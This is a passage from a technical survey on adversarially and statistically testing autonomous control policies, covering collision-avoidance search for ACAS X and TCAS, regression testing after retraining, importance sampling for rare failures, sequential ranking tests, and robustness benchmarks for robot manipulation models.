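The logarithm turns a product into a sum, so maximizing the total of the first reward maximizes the likelihood of the whole sequence. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. The bonus must be large enough that a failure scores higher than a likely near miss. Suppose a collision has a total log-likelihood of −40, while another run has a total of −15 and misses by 20 feet. Without a bonus, the near miss scores −35 and the collision scores −40, so the search prefers the near miss. With a bonus of 100, the collision scores 60.

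The adversary has no hard limit on the size of its disturbances, but unlikely disturbances incur a larger penalty. The method treats mild and severe failures the same. Once the search finds a failure, it only looks for more likely failures.

Lee and colleagues designed a version of the search for simulators whose internal state is hidden. At each step, it chooses only a seed, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run. The search builds a tree of seed sequences, favoring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and completes each run with randomly chosen seeds.

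In a test on an early version of ACAS X, the program searched from 100 starting encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each. It found a near-collision from 18 of them. Random sampling found none in the same computing time.

### Two simulators with the same seeds

The differential version runs two simulators side by side, one with the tested system and the other with a baseline. Both receive the same seeds. With d₁ as the miss distance of the tested system and d₂ as that of the baseline, the final rewards add up as follows:

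| Tested system | Baseline | Total final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Survives | K + d₂ |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Survives | Survives | d₂ − d₁ |
| Survives | Fails | −K − d₁ |

The adversary also receives the log-likelihoods of both runs, so it looks for likely events in which the tested system fails and the baseline stays well clear of failure. It gets no bonus for an encounter that no system could survive, so the baseline partly serves the same purpose as the reference drivers used to judge whether a crash was avoidable.

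Sharing seeds keeps the disturbances identical only while the two systems behave alike. Once one system changes an aircraft's course, the same seed can produce different pilot actions in the two simulators. Some of the difference in outcome may then come from the pilots rather than the systems. Rerunning both simulators with new seeds from that point would show whether the difference persists.

### ACAS X against TCAS

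Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, then ran the reverse search with the same settings. They kept the ten highest-scoring paths (complete simulated sequences of events) from each start, or 27,000 in each direction.

| System that failed | Failing paths | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, with TCAS as the baseline | 28 | 10 |
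| TCAS, with ACAS X as the baseline | 39 | 22 |

The result favours ACAS X, as the large random simulations did. Starting encounters are a better unit of comparison than paths, because up to ten paths can come from one start and may be nearly identical. Even so, if the two systems were equally easy to break, a split of 32 starts at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5 percent of the time.

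These counts depend on how long the program searched and how many paths it kept from each starting encounter, so they are not failure rates. In random simulations based on the same model of air traffic, TCAS had 1.25 times as many near-collisions as ACAS X. The ratio in the differential search was 1.4 for paths and 2.2 for starting encounters.

The search also found cases where the older system, TCAS, does better. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later. This helped it halve the number of alerts in one set of simulations, but it leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second toward another in level flight. ACAS X was too late in telling the climbing aircraft to level off, whereas TCAS warned both aircraft earlier. The researchers judged that all the ACAS X failures would be rare in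 real operation.

TCAS failed in a different way. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude. Following the instructions brought them closer. TCAS then reversed its instructions, but the pilots' delay in responding led to two more crossings and a near-collision. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not change them.

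Neither system is a neural network, so these results are not evidence about how learned policies compare. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied a simpler differential search to neural policies for five simulated control tasks. The researchers trained a second policy, the challenger, only on recorded rollouts of the first, then searched for starting conditions from which the challenger earned a higher return. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the policies had almost equal average returns of 3,926 and 4,004, yet the search found about 1,500 starts from which the challenger did better. This count includes leads of any size, and the researchers did not search for starts that favoured the original policy. It therefore shows that the original could improve, but not that the challenger is better overall.

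### Checking a new version against an old one

Developers face the same comparison whenever they retrain a policy. With ordinary software, they can often focus their testing on the parts that a change affects. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing for robots, argues that this approach fails for autonomous systems. Retraining can alter a network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

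Replaying the old version's failures is a natural check, but it favours the new version for the reason given above. In Breakout, replacing the attacked policy with another of similar strength would have appeared to fix about three quarters of its failures. He and colleagues' results show why a new search is necessary. They retrained their original policies on the rollouts in which the challenger had done better. They then replayed the old failures and also ran a new two-hour search for failures, with the same program as before. The table gives the average number of failures over five repetitions:

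| Task | Original policy | Retrained policy, old failures replayed | Retrained policy, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

On Walker2D, retraining appeared to remove 98 percent of the failures when measured by replay, but the new search found 58 percent fewer failures than before. The retrained policy was better by both measures, but replay greatly overstated the improvement.

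Results from the old version can help testers decide which tests to run first. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tested five updates to conventional cruise-control and lane-keeping software. All 224 tests passed before the updates, and between 7 and 46 failed after each one. The researchers reran the tests, starting with those the old version had come closest to failing. For all three lane-keeping updates, the first test in this order failed, while random orders needed between 3 and 13 tests on average to reach a failure. For an update that halved the cruise control's following distance and weakened its braking, this order took nine tests to reach the first failure, compared with about three in random order, although it still moved most of the failures earlier. The old version's near misses are therefore a less reliable guide when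 an update changes behaviour substantially.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a single past failure into a family of variants with the same underlying cause. Engineers can rerun these variants after an update to see whether the fault has persisted, weakened or disappeared. This helps reveal a repair that works only in the exact scene that exposed the fault, but the method does not search for new faults.

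A differential search can look for those. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, compared the original version of InterFuser, a neural network that drives a simulated car, with a version retrained on additional data. Their program changes a scene in a way that should affect the driving, for example by adding a pedestrian in front of the car, which should make it slow down. It then looks for scenes with a large value of

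|V(new) − V(old)|

where V measures how far a version departs from the expected change, and is zero if it behaves as expected. In one scene, the program added rain and a pedestrian on a crossing. The original version stopped at a safe distance, while the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, a single search can find both improvements and new faults. When moving slowly, the retrained version tended to do worse with a pedestrian very close on its left and better in the dark. However, most of the search may go toward whichever kind of case gives larger differences. If new faults are the main concern, a search that rewards only failures of the retrained version is more suitable.

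Some differences between versions are only simulator noise. Yousefizadeh and colleagues reran every scene in which the difference exceeded a threshold and took the median of three runs. Of these 412 differences, 53 (about 13 percent) then fell below the threshold. To keep the scenes realistic, the researchers started the search from recorded driving and penalized departures from it. This brought the scenes about twice as close to the recordings, but reduced the average difference between the versions from 1.41 to 0.91.

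Retraining can also affect how well a simulator predicts real driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends identifying which earlier comparisons between simulation and reality still apply to the new version, and repeating the measurements only for the claims that the update affects.

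## How many trials a ranking needs

Policies good enough to deploy seldom fail in ordinary conditions, so a tester who compares them by running random trials may see no failures and have no basis for ranking them.

### No failures in n trials

If a policy fails each rollout independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 rollouts can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the policy fails less than once in 1,000 rollouts.

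Suppose policy A fails once in 10,000 rollouts and policy B once in 100,000. After 3,000 rollouts of each, there is a 72 percent chance that neither has failed. In that case the two policies are tied, although A fails ten times as often as B.

Seeing a few failures is not enough either. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about

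n = 7.8 (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts of each policy, where p₁ and p₂ are the two small failure probabilities. Telling a policy that fails once in 1,000 rollouts from one that fails once in 2,000 takes about 47,000 rollouts of each.

The numbers are far larger for cars on real roads. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the 3/n rule with n in miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that testing would need new methods as well as more miles.

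### Learning from a policy's weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early demonstration of such a method in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which tested policies for two simulated tasks. In one, a car had to follow a race track without hitting a wall, and the starting condition was the shape of the track. In the other, a humanoid with 21 joints had to stay standing from a given starting posture, failing if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The typical humanoid policy, trained for fewer than 300,000 rollouts, fell once in 110,000 rollouts. Even 300,000 random test rollouts would have had a 6.5 percent chance of including no falls.

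The researchers trained a second network to predict the probability f(x) that a policy fails from starting condition x. The finished policy fails too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used records from its training, which required no new rollouts. Earlier versions had failed more often, partly because training adds random noise to the actions. The predictor also received the stage of training and the amount of any added noise, so that it could adjust its estimate for the finished version.

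To find a failure, their program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random postures and ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this until the policy failed. The table gives medians over five policies per task:

| Task | Rollouts per failure, random testing | Rollouts per failure, guided search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

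For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the process was about 61 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the postures from which the humanoid had fallen during training. Finding a fall this way typically took 10,000 rollouts, but for one of the five policies the method found none. That policy had learned to handle those postures but could still fall from others.

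### Importance sampling

A guided search does not show how often a policy fails in ordinary use, because it picks unusually risky conditions. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws starting conditions from a distribution q that favours likely failures, and gives each failure a weight that reflects how much more often q produces that condition than ordinary use does:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ Cₜ · d(xₜ)/q(xₜ)

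Here P̂ is the estimated failure probability, n is the number of rollouts, and d(x) is the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use. Cₜ is 1 if rollout t fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true failure probability, as long as q gives some chance to every condition from which the policy can fail.

Suppose one start in 1,000 is hard, and a robot falls from 10 percent of hard starts and never from the others. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000. The tester runs 1,000 rollouts, half of them from hard starts, and sees about 50 falls. Hard starts are 500 times as common in this sample as in ordinary use, so each fall counts as 1/500 of a fall. The estimated failure probability is (50 × 1/500)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14 percent. Random testing would need about 526,000 rollouts for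 the same precision.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to d(x) · √f(x), if f is the true failure probability. If the policy is 100 times as likely to fail from one start as from another, the first start then gets ten times as many rollouts, relative to its ordinary frequency. To sample from this distribution, their program drew ordinary starts and kept each one with probability √f(x).

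They then counted how many rollouts it took to come within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95 percent of the time:

| Task | Random testing | Importance sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

These savings are smaller than those of the guided search, because the search needs to find only one weakness, while an accurate estimate requires rollouts from every kind of start that contributes much to the total.

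### Choosing among 50 versions

The researchers used the same method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at equal intervals during training. They left out the earliest stage, when the policy fell often. After 500,000 rollouts of random testing, 36 versions had never fallen, so the choice among them would have been random. Importance sampling soon made the weaker versions fall, and the version selected this way was more than three times as reliable.

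To measure each version's true reliability, the researchers ran 160,000 random rollouts of all 50, which took 231 days of processor time. Two versions never fell in these rollouts. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, and the final version was not a robust choice.

All 50 versions came from one training run. Comparing policies from different developers would require training records for each policy, which a tester often can't obtain. The predictor may also be better for one policy than for another. This doesn't bias the comparison on average, but it makes the estimate less precise for the policy with the worse predictor.

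### When weak and strong versions fail differently

The method assumes that weak versions of a policy fail from the same starts as strong ones. Uesato and colleagues explain what this requires with a simplified model in which the failure probability is g(x) · h(θ), where g is the difficulty of start x and h is the fragility of version θ of the policy. If the finished version is 1,000 times less likely to fail from every start than a weak version, the predictor can overestimate every risk and still identify the right starts, because only the ratios between the starts' risks matter.

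The assumption fails if training removes the common failures and leaves one that was rare among the weak versions. In the earlier example, suppose the robot also always falls from one unusual posture, which makes up 1 in 5,000 ordinary starts, and the predictor rates this posture as safe. The true failure probability is now 3 in 10,000. About nine times in ten, none of the 500 rollouts from supposedly safe starts includes the posture, and the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, one extra fall with a weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate is usually about a third of the true value.

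Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided method and using the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. Their predictor for the humanoid assigned a higher risk to postures unlike any in its records.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*. They write that failures found in simulators or related policies often do not transfer to the system of interest, so they correct the predictions with a limited number of tests on that system. Their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods, but it looks for varied failures and does not estimate how often they occur.

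*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains the predictor on rollouts of the current policy and, in two of its five tasks, collects new rollouts after each update. This reduces the reliance on weaker versions of the policy, but a good policy fails rarely, which leaves the predictor few failures to learn from. The method also gives every candidate condition some chance of selection, so a wrong prediction cannot entirely exclude a condition.

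*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture to limit the weights. If at least 10 percent of the rollouts come from the ordinary distribution, no failure can have a weight above 10. The paper combines this limit with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of trials.

Disturbances that change throughout a run are harder to handle because the weight is a product with one factor per step. If each of 100 factors is 1.1, the weight is almost 14,000, and a single failure can dominate the estimate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer choose the distribution of each disturbance according to the system's current state. In four tasks, their estimates were more accurate than those from random testing and earlier importance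 sampling methods. The same problem arises with language models, where *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can collapse if the sampling rarely reaches some of the failures, even when it produces many others.

### Variation between training runs, adversaries and rollouts

A comparison by adversarial testing has more sources of chance variation than a comparison by random trials. Training the same policy again gives a different network, training the adversary again gives a different attack, and each rollout has its own random events. If a tester averages over T training runs, A adversaries for each trained policy and R rollouts for each adversary, the standard error of the average is

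√(σ_T²/T + σ_A²/(TA) + σ_R²/(TAR))

where each σ is the standard deviation from one source. Suppose these are 300 points between training runs, 200 between adversaries and 1,000 between rollouts. With three training runs, three adversaries for each and 1,000 rollouts for each adversary, the standard error is 186 points. Using 10,000 rollouts instead of 1,000 leaves it at 186, while using ten training runs instead of three reduces it to 102.

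Variation between training runs matters only when the tester compares training methods. A company choosing between two finished networks will deploy one of them, so it needs more adversaries and rollouts but does not need to train more networks.

Few studies have enough training runs to rank methods by this standard. Andam and colleagues, for example, trained each method only three times. Six results can be divided evenly between two methods in 20 ways, and in two of those the same method gets the three best results, so even a separation that complete would occur by chance 10 percent of the time. With five runs of each method, it would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

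### The lowest of many noisy results

Reporting the lowest result from many attackers adds a bias. Suppose 432 attackers are equally strong and each would reduce a policy's expected return to 1,000. Each measured average is a little too high or too low by chance, and the lowest of them belongs to an attacker that was lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest average is too low by about three standard errors:

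| Number of equally strong attackers | Typical error of the lowest average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors |
| 100 | 2.5 standard errors |
| 432 | 3.0 standard errors |
| 2,328 | 3.5 standard errors |

If individual returns have a standard deviation of 500 and the tester runs each attacker 25 times, the standard error is 100 and the reported worst case is about 700 instead of 1,000. With 1,000 runs per attacker, the standard error is 16 and the reported worst case is about 953. The bias is smaller when the attackers differ in strength, because fewer of them could plausibly produce the lowest average.

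This bias can change a ranking because it is larger for policies with more variable returns. Suppose 432 equally strong attackers each reduce policies A and B to an expected return of 1,000, but the standard deviation of individual returns is 200 for A and 800 for B. With 25 rollouts per attacker, the lowest average return is about 880 for A and 520 for B. A appears much more robust, although the two policies are equally robust. Trying more attackers on one policy than on the other has a similar effect.

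The remedy is to run the chosen attacker again on fresh rollouts, with new random events, and to report only the new average. Luck in the first set of rollouts does not carry over to the second, so the new average is an unbiased estimate of this attacker's effect on the policy. In a search with 432 attackers and 1,000 rollouts each, another 1,000 rollouts increase the total number by only 0.2 percent.

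A tester can also save rollouts by screening. If the tester runs 432 attackers 50 times each, the strongest 20 another 1,000 times each, and the final choice another 5,000 times, the total is 46,600 rollouts. Running every attacker 1,000 times would take 432,000. Screening may discard the strongest attacker by chance, but the average over the last 5,000 rollouts still describes the chosen attacker correctly. To learn how much the result depends on the search itself, the tester has to repeat the whole search.

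### Paired trials

Running both policies under the same conditions removes some of the variation between rollouts. If each policy's returns have standard deviation σ and the paired returns have correlation ρ, the difference in each pair has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the tester needs a fifth as many trials for the same precision as with independently chosen conditions.

The same applies to counts of failures. Suppose each policy fails as follows in 1,000 shared scenes:

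| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 958 | 2 |
| A fails | 10 | 30 |

Policy A fails 40 times and policy B fails 32 times. If the policies were equally reliable and had been tested in separate scenes, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. But they were tested in the same scenes, so the comparison depends only on the 12 scenes where one failed and the other didn't. A failed in ten of these and B in two. Equally reliable policies would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4 percent of the time.

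Pairing also helps on real robots, where lighting and object positions are hard to reproduce. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starts, without knowing which policies they were running. The rankings from these pairs matched a ranking based on 4,284 rollouts more closely than the results of a conventional fixed-task test did.

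Pairing saves fewer trials when the adversary reacts to the policy, because once the policies act differently, the two rollouts diverge and their returns become less correlated.

### Tests that can stop early

A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant difference will too often report a difference that isn't real. With five equally spaced checks, each at the 5 percent significance level, two identical policies will appear different about 14 percent of the time.

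Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, designed a test, N-SCORE, that allows a check after every trial. Each policy receives a score r between 0 and 1 in each trial. The evidence X that the new policy is better starts at 1 and changes as follows:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ · (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program chooses from earlier results. The test stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5 percent. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

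With ξ fixed at 0.5, X rises by 50% when only the new policy succeeds, falls by 50% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss raise X to 25.6, which ends the test. If the new policy loses once, it needs ten wins to end the test.

Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing results for two robot-arm policies, one trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned, the other trained on a single task. There were five tasks in simulation and five on real robots. The table gives the total number of rollouts needed, counting the full number for any task that remained undecided:

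| Setting | Fixed number of rollouts | Early stopping, success or failure only | Early stopping, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The third column shows STEP, an earlier test designed for success-or-failure scores, and the fourth shows N-SCORE. Partial credit scores the share of the task completed, so a robot that nearly finishes scores higher than one that never moves. Most of the reduction in rollouts came from early stopping and partial credit rather than from N-SCORE itself. An existing general test needed almost the same number of rollouts in simulation (604) and fewer on real robots (260).

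Partial credit also measures something different from the completion rate. A policy can have a higher average score because it gets further in most runs, yet complete the task less often.

Even with early stopping, comparing policies that rarely fail takes many trials, because X stays the same when both policies succeed. If the old policy fails once in 1,000 rollouts and the new one once in 10,000, the test with ξ = 0.5 typically needs about 9,000 pairs of trials.

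### Confidence intervals on ranks

Ranking several policies requires many pairwise comparisons, and each one adds a chance of error. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and 15 policies form 105. The standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate equally among the pairs. To keep the overall error rate within 10 percent for seven policies, each comparison may be wrong only about 0.5 percent of the time, so each needs more trials.

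When *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) decides one pair of policies, it reassigns that pair's share of the permitted error to the pairs that are still undecided. It also chooses which policy to run next based on the comparisons that remain. On one set of four robot-arm policies, this halved the number of trials compared with the Bonferroni correction. In artificial data with ten policies, it took 3,259 trials instead of 5,191, but with five policies it saved only 8 percent.

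The method leaves policies tied when the evidence is insufficient. These ties give each policy a range of possible ranks. The best possible rank is one more than the number of policies that the test has shown to be better, and the worst possible rank leaves room below only for those it has shown to be worse. Applied to seven policies from RoboArena, the results of Badithela and colleagues give these ranges:

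| Policy | Average progress | Rank after 2,450 trials | Rank after 5,106 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 0.459 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| PG-FAST | 0.430 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| PG-FAST-Spec | 0.428 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| PG-FSQ | 0.419 | 1–6 | 1–5 |
| PG-Diff | 0.403 | 1–6 | 1–5 |
| π₀ | 0.350 | 4–6 | 6 |
| PG-Bin | 0.051 | 7 | 7 |

At either point, there is at least a 90 percent chance that all seven ranges are correct. After more than 5,000 trials, the order of the top five policies was still uncertain. The method used for the benchmark's public leaderboard ranked all seven policies at both points, but two pairs swapped places as more data arrived.

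AnyRank can also use earlier evidence, such as simulated results, to decide at the start how to divide the permitted error. Poor evidence may increase the number of trials needed, but it does not raise the error rate. Even good evidence may save few trials. In a towel-folding test, simulated results that closely matched the real ones reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195. A tester could use the results of adversarial attacks in the same way, as long as the shares are fixed before the ordinary trials begin.

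### When an adversary chooses the conditions

N-SCORE and AnyRank assume that trials are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Trials against a learned adversary can satisfy this assumption if the tester freezes the adversary after training, discards the training rollouts and runs the policies from fresh random starts. The 3/n limit, paired comparisons and both sequential methods then remain valid, but they describe performance against that adversary only.

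The tester can also run each policy against the strongest attacker found for it. N-SCORE then compares the two policies under those attacks, with a known error rate. That error rate doesn't apply to their true worst cases, because the search may have missed stronger attackers.

If the adversary is still learning, earlier results influence later conditions, so the trials are no longer independent. N-SCORE then gives a much weaker guarantee, as long as both policies face the same condition in each trial. If the new policy were no better in any allowed condition, X could not grow on average, however the adversary used past results to choose conditions. When X reaches the threshold, the tester can conclude that the new policy is better in at least one condition, but not that it is better overall. An adversary that looks for the old policy's failures could push X past the threshold even if the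 two policies fail equally often in ordinary use. AnyRank does not give even this guarantee, because it runs the policies in separate trials that need not share a condition.

With importance sampling, the program can update its failure predictor after every rollout and the estimate will remain unbiased, as long as the program records the probability of choosing each start before running it and never excludes a start from which the policy could fail. Most of the attacks in earlier sections do not meet these conditions. For example, a network that always reports the most harmful false speed never produces any other reading, so its results cannot be converted into a failure probability for ordinary driving.

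## What stress tests show about current robot manipulation policies

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output movements. Designers start with a network that has already learned from web data how images relate to text, then train it further on robot recordings (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). Most also receive the arm's current position and output several future movements at a time.

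Developers usually compare robot manipulation policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table, for example by putting soup in a basket. Its four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) contain ten tasks each, and each task has 50 fixed starting states. A full test takes 2,000 rollouts, and the score is the share that succeed.

### Six policies within two percentage points

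LIBERO scores are now too high to tell good policies apart. A September comparison, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026), ran six released policies through the full test three times. Their average scores ranged from 96.52 to 98.10 percent, a difference of about 32 rollouts in 2,000. Several policies ranked next to each other differed by less than a single policy's score varied between runs.

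The scores are high partly because the test repeats the training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instructions, objects and backgrounds are the same in training and testing, and that the objects' positions barely differ. A policy can therefore succeed by replaying a memorized movement. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with soup, a policy told to pick up the salad dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped where the bottle usually stood.

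LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues used it to test OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅. Success rates fell from above 90 percent to near zero when the objects had moved or the task had changed slightly. With moved objects on the Goal suite, π₀.₅ still succeeded in 38 percent of rollouts and the other two in none. The altered test showed a difference between π₀.₅ and the other policies that the standard scores had not, but it did not distinguish OpenVLA from π₀.

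### Altered scenes and altered hardware

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 altered tasks. Each task changes one of seven things: the object layout, camera viewpoint, arm's starting pose, instruction, lighting, background or image noise. Changes to the camera viewpoint and starting pose hurt performance most across the ten policies tested. π₀ succeeded in 94.2 percent of standard rollouts, but in only 13.8 percent with a changed viewpoint and 6.0 percent with a changed starting pose.

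Reworded instructions did less harm, partly because some policies hardly used the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well on the Object suite when the instruction was left blank, but its success rate fell almost to zero when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. Similarly, the underwater robot looked robust to swapped camera images because it hardly used them.

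Wang and colleagues ran their six policies on the same altered tasks and on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of reworded instructions. The averages in the third column leave out changes to the instruction:

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Altered scenes, average | Altered scenes, worst kind | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.10% | 73.9% | 40.2% (camera) | 75.7% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.92% | 78.8% | 57.0% (camera) | 82.2% |
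| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.88% | 75.1% | 38.4% (starting pose) | 74.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.63% | 80.5% | 52.6% (starting pose) | 70.5% |
| FastWAM | 96.55% | 70.7% | 44.7% (camera) | 51.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.52% | 85.3% | 70.6% (camera) | 71.3% |

π₀.₅ has the lowest score on standard tasks but the highest average on altered scenes, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 drops from first to fifth. Wang and colleagues judge that only the runs of π₀.₅, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM followed the official procedure closely enough for a strict comparison. Among these three, π₀.₅ is last on standard tasks by 0.03 points and first on altered scenes by 10 points.

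*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and introduced eleven kinds of robot fault, such as a bumped camera, a miscalibrated arm, a different control rate or worn gripper pads. Each fault had five levels of severity, and each policy ran 500 rollouts per condition. The researchers checked that a controller or at least one policy could solve each condition. Averaged over eight policies, the success rate fell from 93 percent without a fault to 77 percent at the middle level of severity and 51 percent at the highest.

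X-VLA scored highest of the eight policies on the standard benchmark, at 97.6 percent, but ranked sixth when faults were added, at 71.0 percent. It averaged only 43 percent when the fixed camera had changed. With a miscalibrated arm, it succeeded in 96.8 percent of rollouts, more than any other policy. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because X-VLA outputs target positions for the gripper, so it can keep correcting an error that builds up in policies that output changes in position. X-VLA ranks second on the four faults that don't affect the camera images, so a benchmark with fewer camera faults would have ranked it higher.

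### Changed order or wider gaps

The rank correlation used earlier for training methods shows how much of the standard order survives. The published scores give these values:

| Comparison | Policies | Standard scores | Altered scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues | 10 | 76.5–97.6% | 15.6–69.6% | 0.82 |
| LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues | 8 | 83.8–97.6% | 55.0–84.6% | 0.57 |
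| LIBERO-Plus, Wang and colleagues | 6 | 96.5–98.1% | 70.7–85.3% | −0.37 |

The gaps between policies grew in all three comparisons. The ranking stayed mostly the same where standard scores varied widely, because the weakest policies on standard tasks were also the weakest on altered ones. It was much less stable among policies with nearly equal standard scores. Five of the eight policies in LIBERO-RIG had standard scores within one percentage point of each other, and among those five the correlation between standard and altered scores was −0.3.

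These negative values do not show that better policies are more fragile. With six policies, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.37 would occur about half the time even if the two rankings were unrelated. A more cautious reading is that a lead of one or two points on LIBERO is little help in predicting which policy will do better in altered scenes.

### Test settings and faulty instructions

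Success rates also depend on conditions that a benchmark's users may not notice. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (November 2026), Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues changed three such conditions without changing the policies.

The researchers first changed the position of the target object, which is exactly the same in all 50 starting states in six of the ten Object tasks. They moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only placements where a separate policy succeeded at least 75 percent of the time, to show that the task was still achievable. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8 percent in standard rollouts to 22.1 percent at the new placements, while π₀.₅'s fell from 98.2 to 89.5 percent.

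The second condition was the number of movements the arm carries out before the policy receives new images. The public settings for π₀.₅ use 50 movements, or 2.5 seconds. Reducing this to ten raised its success on the standard Object tasks from 85.7 to 98.2 percent, and at the new placements from 40.2 to 89.5 percent. The success rates of X-VLA, which normally uses 30, hardly changed. X-VLA leads π₀.₅ by 13 points on the standard tasks if each policy keeps its own setting, but the two are practically tied if both use ten.

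The third was the instruction text. The program behind LIBERO-Plus had added its own settings to 84.7 percent of the instructions, so a policy told to put soup in a basket also received text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text changed the success rates of eight policies by at most 8.2 points, but it raised the success rates of SmolVLA, a small policy, and a version of SmolVLA trained on LIBERO-Plus by up to 51.7 points. On the altered Object tasks, π₀ led the retrained SmolVLA by 36.5 points with the faulty instructions and trailed it by 12.4 points with the corrected ones.

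Such clear reversals were uncommon. When Ide and colleagues reduced the number of movements from 50 to 10 for five policies, none of the 40 pairwise comparisons reversed, although the gaps between policies changed. Fei and colleagues did not test SmolVLA, so the faulty text may have had little effect on their ranking.

### Fixed alterations and searched ones

All of these benchmarks test every policy on the same list of alterations and score it by its success rate over that list. The score is therefore an average over harder conditions, not the result of a separate search for the conditions that make each policy fail.

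Ranking the six policies in the table by their worst kind of alteration instead of the average moves FastWAM from last place to fourth and GR00T-N1.7 from fourth to last. This is only a small step towards the worst case, because each policy's worst-alteration score is still an average over many tasks. A search could look for the worst task and the worst camera position within it.

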